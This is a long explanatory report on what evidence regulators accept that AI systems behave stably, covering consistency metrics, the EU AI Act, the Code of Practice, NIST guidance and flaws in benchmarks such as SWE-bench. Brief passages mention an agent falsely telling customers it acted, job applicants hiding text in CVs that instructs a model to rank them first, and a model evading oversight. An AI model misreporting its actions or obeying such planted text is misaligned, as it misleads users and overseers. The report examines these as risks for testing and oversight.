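# Testing AI systems under realistic conditions: what evidence regulators accept that a system behaves stably

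## What is being tested and what stability means

Before an AI system is released, a regulator deciding whether to allow its use has mostly test results to go on. The regulator has to infer from those results how the system will behave in use, when nobody has selected the people or written the requests in advance. This inference can be wrong even when every test result is correct. Regulators have to make the same inference about software that reads medical scans, automated vehicles, and language-model assistants that act on customers' accounts.

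Suppose a company lets an AI agent handle refunds. An agent is a system that uses tools over many steps and chooses its own next step. This one reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the refund policy and sends the money. It handles 20,000 requests a month. The agent's provider, the organisation that developed it and put it on the market, claims that it pays the wrong person in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests, which would mean fewer than 20 misdirected payments a month. Checking a rate that low takes thousands of test runs, but first someone has to settle what the claim covers.

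A regulator would be wrong to read the provider's figure of 1 wrong payment in 1,000 requests as the rate of all refund errors, because it excludes payments of the wrong amount to the right customer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on 15 language models in simulated airline customer service. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation across the models, as judged by another language model. The provider's figure also counts requests rather than payments, so if the agent turns down half the requests, 1 in 500 payments is wrong.

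### The model and the system around it

The refund agent contains a language model, the trained component that turns the customer's words into an answer or a next action. The system is the whole product around that model: its instructions, the policy text, the order database, the payment tool, the filters and any human check on large refunds. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*, a guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI, 2026), makes the same distinction and shows how the effects of one fault, making things up, differ between models and systems. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy. If the chatbot has tools, it may also process the wrong refund or tell the customer it has done something it hasn't.

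Testing the model alone can make the system look safer or less safe than it is. The model may pick the right customer every time in a written exercise while the system pays the wrong one, because the database returns an out-of-date account. A model that makes mistakes may also be part of a safe system, if the payment tool only sends money back to the card that paid. The provider's claim is about the system's payments, so the evidence for it has to come from the system.

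Much published testing evaluates models, usually with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Singapore AISI regards benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond (exam-style questions) and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) as a starting point that rarely carries over directly to real use. A deployment-like test runs the whole system with users, inputs, tools, load and surroundings made to resemble those it meets in use. For a system that writes medical documentation, Singapore AISI would have evaluators test with clinician–patient summaries instead of multiple-choice questions.

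The boundary is not sharp. The airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used come from τ-bench, which is a benchmark because its tasks and scoring are fixed. Yet its agent talks with a simulated customer over several turns and can change bookings and issue refunds, which is much closer to the invented agent's work than an exam question. The researchers kept only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks, because earlier reviewers had found errors in the other 24. Twenty-six tasks from one airline are weak evidence for a claim about 20,000 requests a month, even if each task is realistic.

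### Three properties under one name

An AI system is stable if its behaviour remains acceptable across repeated runs of the same input, across input changes that should make no difference, or across time and versions. Each of these kinds of stability needs separate evidence.

Language-model systems can produce different results when given the same request repeatedly. Setting the "temperature" to zero removes the deliberate randomness in the choice of words, but rounding in parallel arithmetic and the way a server groups requests under load still cause some variation. Rabanser and colleagues therefore ran every task five times, at temperature zero wherever the model allowed it, and scored what they call outcome consistency.

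The consistency score for each task is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded, and the agent's overall score is the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent approves a refund request in three runs out of five and denies it in two. Its success share is 0.6 or 0.4, depending on which answer is right, and the task scores 0.04 either way, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents with the same accuracy can differ widely in consistency. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 40 has 60% accuracy and a consistency of 1. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task has the same accuracy but, over many runs, a consistency of about 0.04. A company using the first agent can route the 40 tasks it fails to a person, but it wouldn't know which tasks to route if it used the second.

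All 15 models scored low on this measure, and models released over 24 months showed only small gains in overall reliability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right would also be reliable, making a separate measure redundant, but no current model is always right on realistic tasks. The study was limited to two benchmarks and one way of connecting each model to its tools.

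A change to the input is harmless if the right answer stays the same. For example, a customer may write "Friday morning" or "Friday AM", or a database may return the same fields in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model reword each task in five ways that kept its meaning. In separate runs, they altered the data formats and made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%. Most models coped well with the altered formats and the failing tools. The models differed far more in how well they handled rewording, which is surprising because rewording is surely the most ordinary of these changes.

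Their robustness score is accuracy on the changed tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. This ratio can hide changes in individual results. If a rewording causes the system to pass five tasks it had failed and fail five it had passed, the ratio stays at 1, although ten customers would have received a different outcome. For a claim such as the refund provider's, the regulator would want to see how the result changed for each request.

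Persistence over time is the hardest of these properties to test before release, because some causes of change arise only afterward. The provider may replace the model, the company may rewrite its refund policy or move its database, and customers may learn to phrase requests differently. Some changes are also unannounced. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its *Best Practice* for automated evaluations that a host may serve a degraded model, for instance after storing its numbers at lower precision or changing a configuration, and that summary scores may not reveal the problem. The Network, whose members include the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, adds that different hosts may offer the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.

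There is less evidence on this property than on the other two. The Network and Singapore AISI warn about drift from practical experience but do not measure how often or how far deployed systems drift. Rabanser and colleagues recommend retesting at regular intervals, but their experiment compares models with different release dates rather than tracking one agent over time. It still follows that a test result applies only to the version tested. If the refund provider tested in March and changed the model in May, the March figure describes a product the company no longer runs.

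### Stable and wrong

Suppose the refund agent identifies customers by surname and postcode, and a father and daughter share both. When the daughter asks for a refund, the agent pays the father. It does so in all five runs, however she words the request, and will keep doing so unless somebody changes the lookup. This task scores a perfect 1 on the formula above, because failing every run is as consistent as succeeding in every run.

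*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) measured how often models give consistent but wrong answers to financial questions. The study tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 questions, mostly from professional exams, with known right answers. The models answered the questions in their original form and in sets of three variants, made by changes such as rewording, translating, shuffling the answer options or adding irrelevant text. This gave 23,170 observations, of which 2,014 were wrong answers. Sixty per cent of the wrong answers had a consistency score of 0.8 or higher, a usual cut-off for treating an answer as reliable. Of these, 77.7% were the same wrong answer in every variant.

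The 60% should be compared with the share of all observations above the cut-off, which was nearly 90%. About 6% of the consistent answers were wrong, against about a third of the inconsistent ones. Keeping only the consistent answers would therefore cut the error rate by roughly a third, but most of the wrong answers would still pass the filter. Asking a second model helps less than it would if the models failed independently. Both were consistently wrong on 159 items, whereas independent failures would have produced about 45 such items. These are exam-style questions from one field, and the rate for refund requests could be higher or lower.

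*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compares 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept, and finds that more self-consistent models were more prone to known medical mistakes at a given level of benchmark performance. The association appears across models but not within any single model, so it may reflect some other difference between them. Even so, a high consistency score cannot replace testing on cases with known right answers. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking results against a small labelled sample before relying on agreement in a new field. The refund provider would likewise need a sample of requests for which someone has established, independently of the agent, who should receive the money.

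### What the EU Code requires of the test

A regulator has to judge the quality of the test as well as the stability of the system, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines useful terms for this. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code was published on 10 July 2025 and is a voluntary tool that providers can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The refund agent's provider would normally fall outside it, but the definitions do not depend on the size of the model.

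*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, in the chapter drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These requirements are explicitly for models, but the chapter also asks providers to consider the system architecture and other software around the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee them, and to test under conditions that match the expected context of use.

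Internal validity concerns the test setting itself. Results must be as accurate as scientifically possible there, and free from flaws of method that could undermine them. The glossary's examples of how a provider may show this are many:

- samples that are large enough, with measures of statistical significance and power;
- disclosure of the settings of the test environment, and control of confounding factors;
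- keeping test data out of training;
- repeated runs under different conditions, varying parts of the test such as the prompts or the safeguards;
- detailed inspection of what the model did, step by step;
- protection against biased labelling, for instance by blinding the human graders or reporting how far they agree;
- reasoning traces that evaluators can read, techniques to measure or reduce a model's ability to evade oversight, and disclosure of how the provider creates and manages new evaluations.

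For the refund agent, an internally valid test would establish that the wrong-payment rate among the test requests is what the provider says it is. If two graders disagree about the rightful recipient in a tenth of the cases, a figure of 1 in 1,000 means little. The repeated and varied runs on the list would also provide the evidence about the first two kinds of stability.

External validity concerns whether test results hold in actual use. Under the glossary, evaluations should be calibrated well enough for their results to serve "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A provider may show this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real-world context, and how diverse it is. This list is much shorter, though the requirement is arguably harder to meet. Documenting a difference is also weaker evidence than measuring its effect. The refund provider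 could truthfully record that its own staff wrote all the test requests, in tidy English and from accounts with a single holder, but the regulator still wouldn't know how many misdirected payments the tests missed as a result. The glossary lists these items only as examples, so a regulator could reasonably ask for more.

Reproducibility is the ability to obtain consistent results with the same input data, computational techniques, code and evaluation conditions, so that others can check or improve on them. A provider may show reproducibility through successful peer review or reproduction by independent third parties, or by using public interfaces, technical standards and tools. It may also do so without publication, by securely giving the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing such models, adequate amounts of the data and code, with documentation of the methods and environments.

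A test result can be reproducible even when the system is unstable. Two laboratories might each send the refund agent the same 10,000 requests and find that it misdirects 3% of the payments, but the misdirected payments could be largely different in each laboratory. Conversely, a system can behave the same way every time while its provider has kept too few records for anyone to repeat the test. An evaluation can also meet all three of the Code's requirements on the day of the test but describe an older version of the system by the time the regulator reads it. The Code deals with later changes through post-market monitoring, which runs from the day a model goes on the market until its provider withdraws it.

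## What regulators currently ask for

The binding duties to test whole systems come from the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), rather than from the voluntary Code. They mainly concern systems the Act classes as high-risk, and under a July 2026 amendment none applies before December 2027. In the United States, the main federal guidance on testing is voluntary.

A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside assessment under an EU product law listed in Annex I. The refund agent probably fits neither description. Its provider would have to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, but wouldn't have to show anyone a wrong-payment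 rate before release. A system that filters job applications is a better example for the high-risk rules because Annex III lists that use.

### The provider sets the threshold

Article 9 obliges the provider to run a risk management process, including testing, throughout the system's life. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, tests must ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose. The provider must test the system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit that purpose. The risk that remains after all safety measures must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 gives no figure for the thresholds or the acceptable risk, and it doesn't specify who decides whether the risk is acceptable. In practice, the provider decides first because it runs the process.

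Suppose the provider of the hiring system decides that the system may wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants. In a test on 500 applications from people whom experienced recruiters consider qualified, the system rejects eight, or 1.6%. This observed rate is under the limit, but with a sample of that size the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.9% (the upper 95% confidence limit). The system would therefore fail if the provider required 95% confidence that the true rate is under 2%. Article 9 does not define "probabilistic threshold", and its wording seems to allow either criterion.

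Fixing the threshold beforehand prevents a provider that finds an error rate of 4% from claiming that its limit was 5% all along. But nothing in Article 9 stops a provider from running informal trials first and then setting a threshold it already knows the system will meet.

The provider also has to estimate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Some applicants will hide text in their CVs that instructs the model to rank them first, so a test with only honest applications would be too narrow. Article 9 also requires the provider to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

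The European Commission's *Article 15*, which the July amendment left unchanged, requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects" throughout its life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its interactions with people or other systems. If it continues to learn after release, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. *Recital 74*, an explanatory part of the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

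These words arguably cover all three kinds of stability. "Consistently" would include repeated runs, robustness would include harmless changes of input, and the reference to the system's life covers change over time. But they don't specify how much evidence each kind needs. A provider could claim to have tested for consistency whether it ran each application through the system once or ten times, although running each one once would show nothing about variation between runs. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, presumably because legislators had no agreed ones to cite when they wrote the Act.

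The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13 of the Act, the instructions must also state the expected level of robustness and any known circumstances that could affect it. An employer could therefore read that the hiring system is 94% accurate, but would still need to know which job applications the provider tested it on.

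### Tests on real applicants

Testing the hiring system on real applicants is the surest way to learn how it treats them. Article 9 permits such tests but doesn't require them, and Article 60 sets the conditions for tests outside a regulatory sandbox, which is a controlled trial scheme that an authority supervises. Article 60 applied only to the uses in Annex III when WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) described it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended it to many of the products in Annex I, including medical devices.

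The main conditions in the European Union's 2024 text are these:

- The provider sends a testing plan to the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products) in the country where the test takes place. The authority has to approve the plan, but 30 days of silence count as approval unless national law requires an express decision.
- The provider registers the test in an EU database.
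- The test lasts no longer than it needs to and at most six months, with one possible extension of six more if the provider notifies the authority and explains why.
- The people in the test give informed consent beforehand. They can withdraw at any time without giving reasons. In law enforcement the provider may do without consent if asking would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on them.
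- Suitably qualified people oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides.

The authority can inspect the test without warning, and the provider remains liable for any damage.

These conditions protect applicants, but they also limit what the test can show. Applicants who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse, and they know they are in a trial. If a recruiter reviews every rejection so that it can be reversed, the trial also won't show what happens when the recruiter stops reviewing them. Six months may be too short to include a change in the job market. The evidence is still useful, because real applications from consenting people are much closer to actual use than applications that the provider's staff invented. A provider that reports an Article 60 test should say who declined and what the human reviewers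 corrected. Because an authority's silence can count as approval, a test can go ahead without any official having assessed whether its design is sound.

AI systems in cars, aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery fall mostly under their own sector's law. A new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests of these systems, under a testing plan that the provider agrees with the authority. A state that allows them must write a framework, notify the Commission of it and carry over most of Article 60's conditions, including consent and oversight. The requirement that outputs be reversible is not carried over. This is understandable, because nobody can undo a car's braking, but it means that people in and around the test bear more of the risk.

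### Who sees the results

The provider records all this in the technical documentation, which has to "demonstrate" that the system complies. Annex IV sets its minimum contents. Among other things, the European Union's text requires:

- the testing procedures, the data used in them and the main characteristics of that data;
- the metrics for accuracy and robustness, with an explanation of why they suit the system;
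- test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible;
- the system's known limits, including its accuracy for particular groups of people;
- a description of any changes that the provider has planned in advance;
- the standards applied, or a description of what the provider did instead.

The dates matter because, if the hiring system's provider ran trials in March and set its threshold in April, a complete set of dated reports would show that it set the threshold after the trials. Smaller companies may submit the Annex IV information in a simplified form, which the Omnibus requires outside assessors to accept. The Commission has to draw up this form and will decide how much detail about tests it keeps.

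For most uses in Annex III, including the hiring system, the provider checks its own compliance, signs a declaration and puts the system on the market. No outsider has to read this file before release, but an authority can demand the documents afterward. A biometric system needs a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated, unless its provider has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications in full.

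For the Annex I products that the Act covers directly, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, and the Act's requirements become part of that procedure. Some of those laws let manufacturers assess themselves. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer can do this for a high-risk system only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements on high-risk systems. Otherwise, it has to pay for an outside assessment.

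Assessing an AI agent probably requires skills that an assessor of lifts or toys lacks. The Omnibus partly reflects this in its list of codes that assessors must use when they apply for designation. One code covers systems built on generative AI, and another, for emerging technologies, includes "Agentic AI".

A substantial modification triggers a new assessment. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that its provider planned in advance and described in the original file don't count as substantial. The hiring system may need a new assessment if its language model is replaced, depending on whether that counts as substantial. Rabanser and colleagues' results varied considerably between models, which suggests that it should.

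### Later dates and unfinished standards

The high-risk requirements were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. The European Union moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in Annex I products. According to the recitals to the Omnibus, the delay was largely due to late standards and national authorities that were not yet in place, which made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

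The new dates leave a large gap for older systems. If the provider lawfully sells even one unit of the hiring system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling others of the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. No such deadline applies to systems for private employers, so an employer could still legally be using an untested system in 2031. The provider also has a reason to avoid design changes, including some that would make the system safer, or to describe them as minor.

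Harmonised standards, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing, would turn "appropriate" into something a tester can carry out. Authorities presume that a company following such a standard complies with the matching parts of the Act (a "presumption of conformity"). This presumption begins only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

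Progress on the standards has been uneven. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the quality management standard, EN 18286, was adopted on 12 July 2026 and was due to take effect on 14 October. It concerns how a company organises its work, so it is unlikely to specify how often a hiring system may be wrong. The standard closest to Article 9, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was a draft out for comment in May 2026. The standard on system logs, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, reached the same stage that month and is listed for publication on 30 May 2027. That would leave about six months for the Commission's review and for companies to adapt before the first deadline.

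The standards bodies had already tried to go faster. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it receives a positive response at the comment stage. Any comments are then held for the next version. The law firm CMS reported that several members of the technical committee thought the faster procedure could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Their worry seems reasonable for testing standards, because reviewers often object to the methods. Companies could gain a presumption of conformity by following a first edition whose test methods have known faults that won't be addressed until the second.

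### What providers of general-purpose models must show

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The duty applies whether or not a provider has signed the Code.

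Appendix 3 of the Code sets requirements for evaluations, covering internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. A weak prompt can make a dangerous model look harmless, so signatories must try to match the effort of a capable person trying to misuse the model. They must also test whether their safeguards work, give qualified teams enough time and computing power, and, with some exceptions, bring in independent external evaluators. They report the results to the AI Office around the time of release.

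All of this concerns severe, large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons, so a model could satisfy Appendix 3 and still be a poor choice for sorting job applications.

The Code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. The EU's Omnibus states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. Providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. A provider that does not sign must demonstrate compliance some other way.

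The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

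The Commission's power to run its own evaluation is especially important because it doesn't have to accept a provider's figures. It can check whether a strong result holds with different prompts.

The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of many AI systems built by the same company, or corporate group, as the underlying model. The Office can order the company to give access to the system, explain it, and keep its data. It can also inspect premises and appoint outside experts. If one of these systems is high-risk and needs an outside assessment before release, the Commission is responsible for that assessment and has notified bodies carry it out at the provider's expense. A company that builds a hiring system on someone else's model normally answers to a national authority instead. Different authorities would then supervise the model and the system, and neither would automatically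 see how the two behave together.

### Guidance, audits and an accord in the United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation should demonstrate performance in conditions similar to deployment and document how far the results generalise. This is closer to a deployment-like test than Article 9 is. But organisations do not have to submit the results to anyone, and they decide for themselves how much risk is tolerable.

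NIST AI 800-2 covers one method, automated benchmarking, in more detail. In February 2026, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) described it as a draft recently released for public comment, and the Network's July 2026 guidance still links to the initial public draft. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose job includes helping industry develop voluntary standards, produced the document. Even a final version would therefore give advice on how to run a test without requiring anyone to run one.

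Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which provides for audits starting in 2028. An audit's value as evidence depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor can check that a company followed its own safety plan without running the system, and the plan itself may be weak.

At the federal level, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but it might still produce useful evidence if the auditors can choose their own tests and publish what they find.

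### The Network's guidance for evaluators

The most recent international text is the *Best Practice* document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The non-binding document is for third-party evaluators, who may work for a government or for a company choosing a product, and it covers existing automated tests.

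It advises evaluators to first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. They should then look for a benchmark that measures it, inspect the questions by hand where possible, and check whether the model could have seen the answers in training. A benchmark can no longer distinguish the leading models once they all score near the top. If another model grades the answers, evaluators should compare its grades with human judgements on a representative sample. For a customer-facing product, the prompts and the style of interaction should resemble real use.

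The Network also warns that automating evaluation can skew it towards whatever a machine can score easily. In the hiring example, it matters more whether the system recognised an unusual but strong candidate than whether it extracted an applicant's years of experience, though the second is easier for a machine to score.

*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, mostly covers testing what a model is able to do. It excludes building new tests, interpreting results, red-team testing, agents, expert assessments, studies of how far AI helps people do a task, and "propensity", which is how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

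These exclusions remove much of what a regulator needs to judge stability. The refund provider's claim is about how often an agent does something wrong, which is closer to propensity than to capability. Someone also has to interpret the test results. The Network's reason for excluding agents is fair. They raise extra problems, such as the design of the software around the model, and the Network refers evaluators to other work on these, including that of Rabanser and colleagues. It adds that many of its practices apply to agents anyway and that it may cover the excluded areas later. For now, its ten members have agreed on how to run the simplest kind of test but have published no comparable agreement on how to interpret the results.

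### Deciding without a pass mark

None of the AI Act, the Code, NIST's guidance or the Network's document sets a numerical pass mark for a system's behaviour. The Act comes closest by requiring providers to set their own. Signatories to the Code likewise define and justify their own levels of acceptable risk.

Two hiring systems could both comply with the Act even if one wrongly rejects 1% of qualified applicants and the other 6%, as long as each provider has given a defensible reason for its threshold. An authority that objects to the 6% has no legal limit to compare it with, so it has to argue that the threshold was not appropriate to the purpose, probably against a provider that knows the system far better. Employers can compare the published accuracy figures only if the providers used the same metric on similar applications.

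The case for leaving the number open is still fairly strong. AI systems do too many different things for one number to suit them all, and even within hiring the right metric depends on the employer. The Network gives the example of one firm that wants to avoid missing strong candidates and another that wants to filter out unqualified ones, where a system tuned for the first aim will usually do worse at the second. Technology also changes faster than legislation, so a limit that was ambitious in 2024 might be trivial now, and providers would have little legal reason to do better than the limit. If the limit referred to a public benchmark, providers could train on the questions and pass without improving the system.

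Supporters of fixed thresholds can reply that flexible rules leave the choice of threshold to providers, who have the most to gain from a low one. A provider under commercial pressure will tend to find its existing error rate acceptable. Fixed limits would also treat competitors alike, and a small authority could check them without a team of specialists. Flexible duties create problems for companies too. The EU postponed its requirements partly because companies lacked finished standards for what compliance involved, which suggests that many would have preferred a clear rule to a free choice.

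The argument about fast-moving technology is much stronger against a fixed level of performance than against fixed rules for evidence. A regulator could require every provider to state what counts as a failure, how many cases it tested, how often it repeated each one, which version it used and how confident it is that the true failure rate is below the threshold. The provider with eight wrong rejections in 500 would then have to report the 2.9% alongside the 1.6%, whatever threshold it had chosen. The acceptable level could still differ between hiring and medical diagnosis. The Act already allows for such rules in the harmonised standards and in the common specifications that the Commission may adopt when standards are late or inadequate.

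## Why benchmark scores differ from performance in use

The AI Act lets providers choose their own metrics, and a published benchmark score is the easiest choice because somebody else has already written the tasks and the scoring rule. Suppose the refund agent's provider reports that the agent handled 93.2% of the tasks correctly on a customer-service benchmark. The company using the agent might find that it handles only 81.6% of real requests correctly, even though the score was accurate and the agent hasn't changed. Benchmarks can also understate performance in use, so a regulator can't correct for the difference by subtracting a few points.

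### The wrong thing measured

Benchmark designers cannot measure abilities such as "reasoning" or "helpfulness" directly, so they pick tasks to stand in for them. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting score is evidence about the ability. For example, a written quiz on refund policy would have low construct validity as a measure of whether a system pays refunds to the right customers.

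*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-language question into a working database query. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to (construct validity), and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, since two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

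Their worked example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They judge it generally valid for grade-school maths, but say more clarity is needed when people use it to support the wider claim that a model can reason logically, because the problems also test reading comprehension and arithmetic.

Researchers can partly check construct validity with statistics. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two criteria from measurement theory. Scores on several benchmarks for the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should separate that ability from others (discriminant validity). If three tests of "following company policy" rank models in the same order as a maths exam, they may only be measuring general ability. The check is limited because three written quizzes could agree closely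 even if none of them predicted much about how a system handles payments.

### A different mix of cases

A benchmark can measure the right ability and still contain too many easy cases. The overall success rate is an average of the rates for each kind of case, weighted by how common each kind is:

$$S = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of cases of kind $k$ and $s_k$ is the success rate on them. Suppose the refund agent succeeds on 99% of easy requests and 70% of hard ones. On a benchmark with 80% easy cases, it scores $0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.70$, or 93.2%. If only 40% of real requests are easy, it succeeds on $0.4 \times 0.99 + 0.6 \times 0.70$, or 81.6%. The failure rate rises from 6.8% to 18.4%. At 20,000 requests a month, that means 3,680 failures instead of the 1,360 expected from the benchmark score.

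The mix can also change which of two systems looks better. Suppose a rival agent is slightly worse on easy requests and better on hard ones:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Benchmark (80% easy) | In use (40% easy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | 99% | 70% | 93.2% | 81.6% |
| Rival agent | 95% | 80% | 92.0% | 86.0% |

A company choosing by the benchmark would pick the agent that fails more of its customers.

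Benchmarks often have an unrepresentative mix of cases because their designers use whatever data is available. Bean, Kearns and colleagues found that 12% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied entirely on readily available datasets, and another 27% did so in part. One of their examples is AIME, a maths exam taken without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. The mix of cases in use can also change. If the refund company lets customers settle simple requests through a web form, the agent is left with the disputes.

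A regulator who has the success rate for each kind of case can recalculate the average using the mix of cases that occurs in use. This works only if someone knows that mix and the hard cases in the benchmark are about as hard as those in use. If the provider reports only the 93.2%, the regulator can't make this correction.

### Faulty and leaked test items

SWE-bench Verified, which Singapore AISI mentions as a starting point for evaluators, contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives the code and a description of a fault and has to write a fix, which automated tests accept or reject. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three engineers check each of 1,699 candidate problems. OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that many of the remaining problems were still faulty.

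The February 2026 audit covered 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, and found material flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced solution details that the task didn't require, such as a function name that isn't in the description. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that weren't requested in the description.

OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems (16.4%). It audited only problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Broken tests are likely to be more common among problems that a good model keeps failing, so the 59.4% rate cannot be applied to the whole benchmark. The true share of flawed problems in the benchmark could be higher than 16.4%, because nobody audited the other 362. Some of those might have tests so lenient that a wrong fix passes, and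 an audit of failures would tend to miss them.

Leaked answers inflate scores. OpenAI used a model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, and all three could reproduce either the original human fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A leaked answer can therefore let a model pass a faulty test that a solution based only on the description would fail. OpenAI's audit doesn't estimate how many points of any model's score came from memory.

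OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. Later in 2026 it withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while human engineers counted 249.

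By then the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task scores 70%, so about 10 of those 80 points must have come from broken tasks. Lenient tests probably explain some of those 10 points. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

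Buyers judge OpenAI's models by these scores, so the company has an interest in which benchmarks people trust. But both audits contradict its own earlier work or advice, and the first includes examples that anyone can check against the public code. Because of the audits, a SWE-bench Verified score that a provider submitted in good faith in 2025 could have lost much of its value as evidence a year later, even though the system had not changed.

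### The same model in different software

A model needs software, usually called a harness, to pass it each task, carry out its actions and decide how much of the history it can see. The harness greatly affects scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

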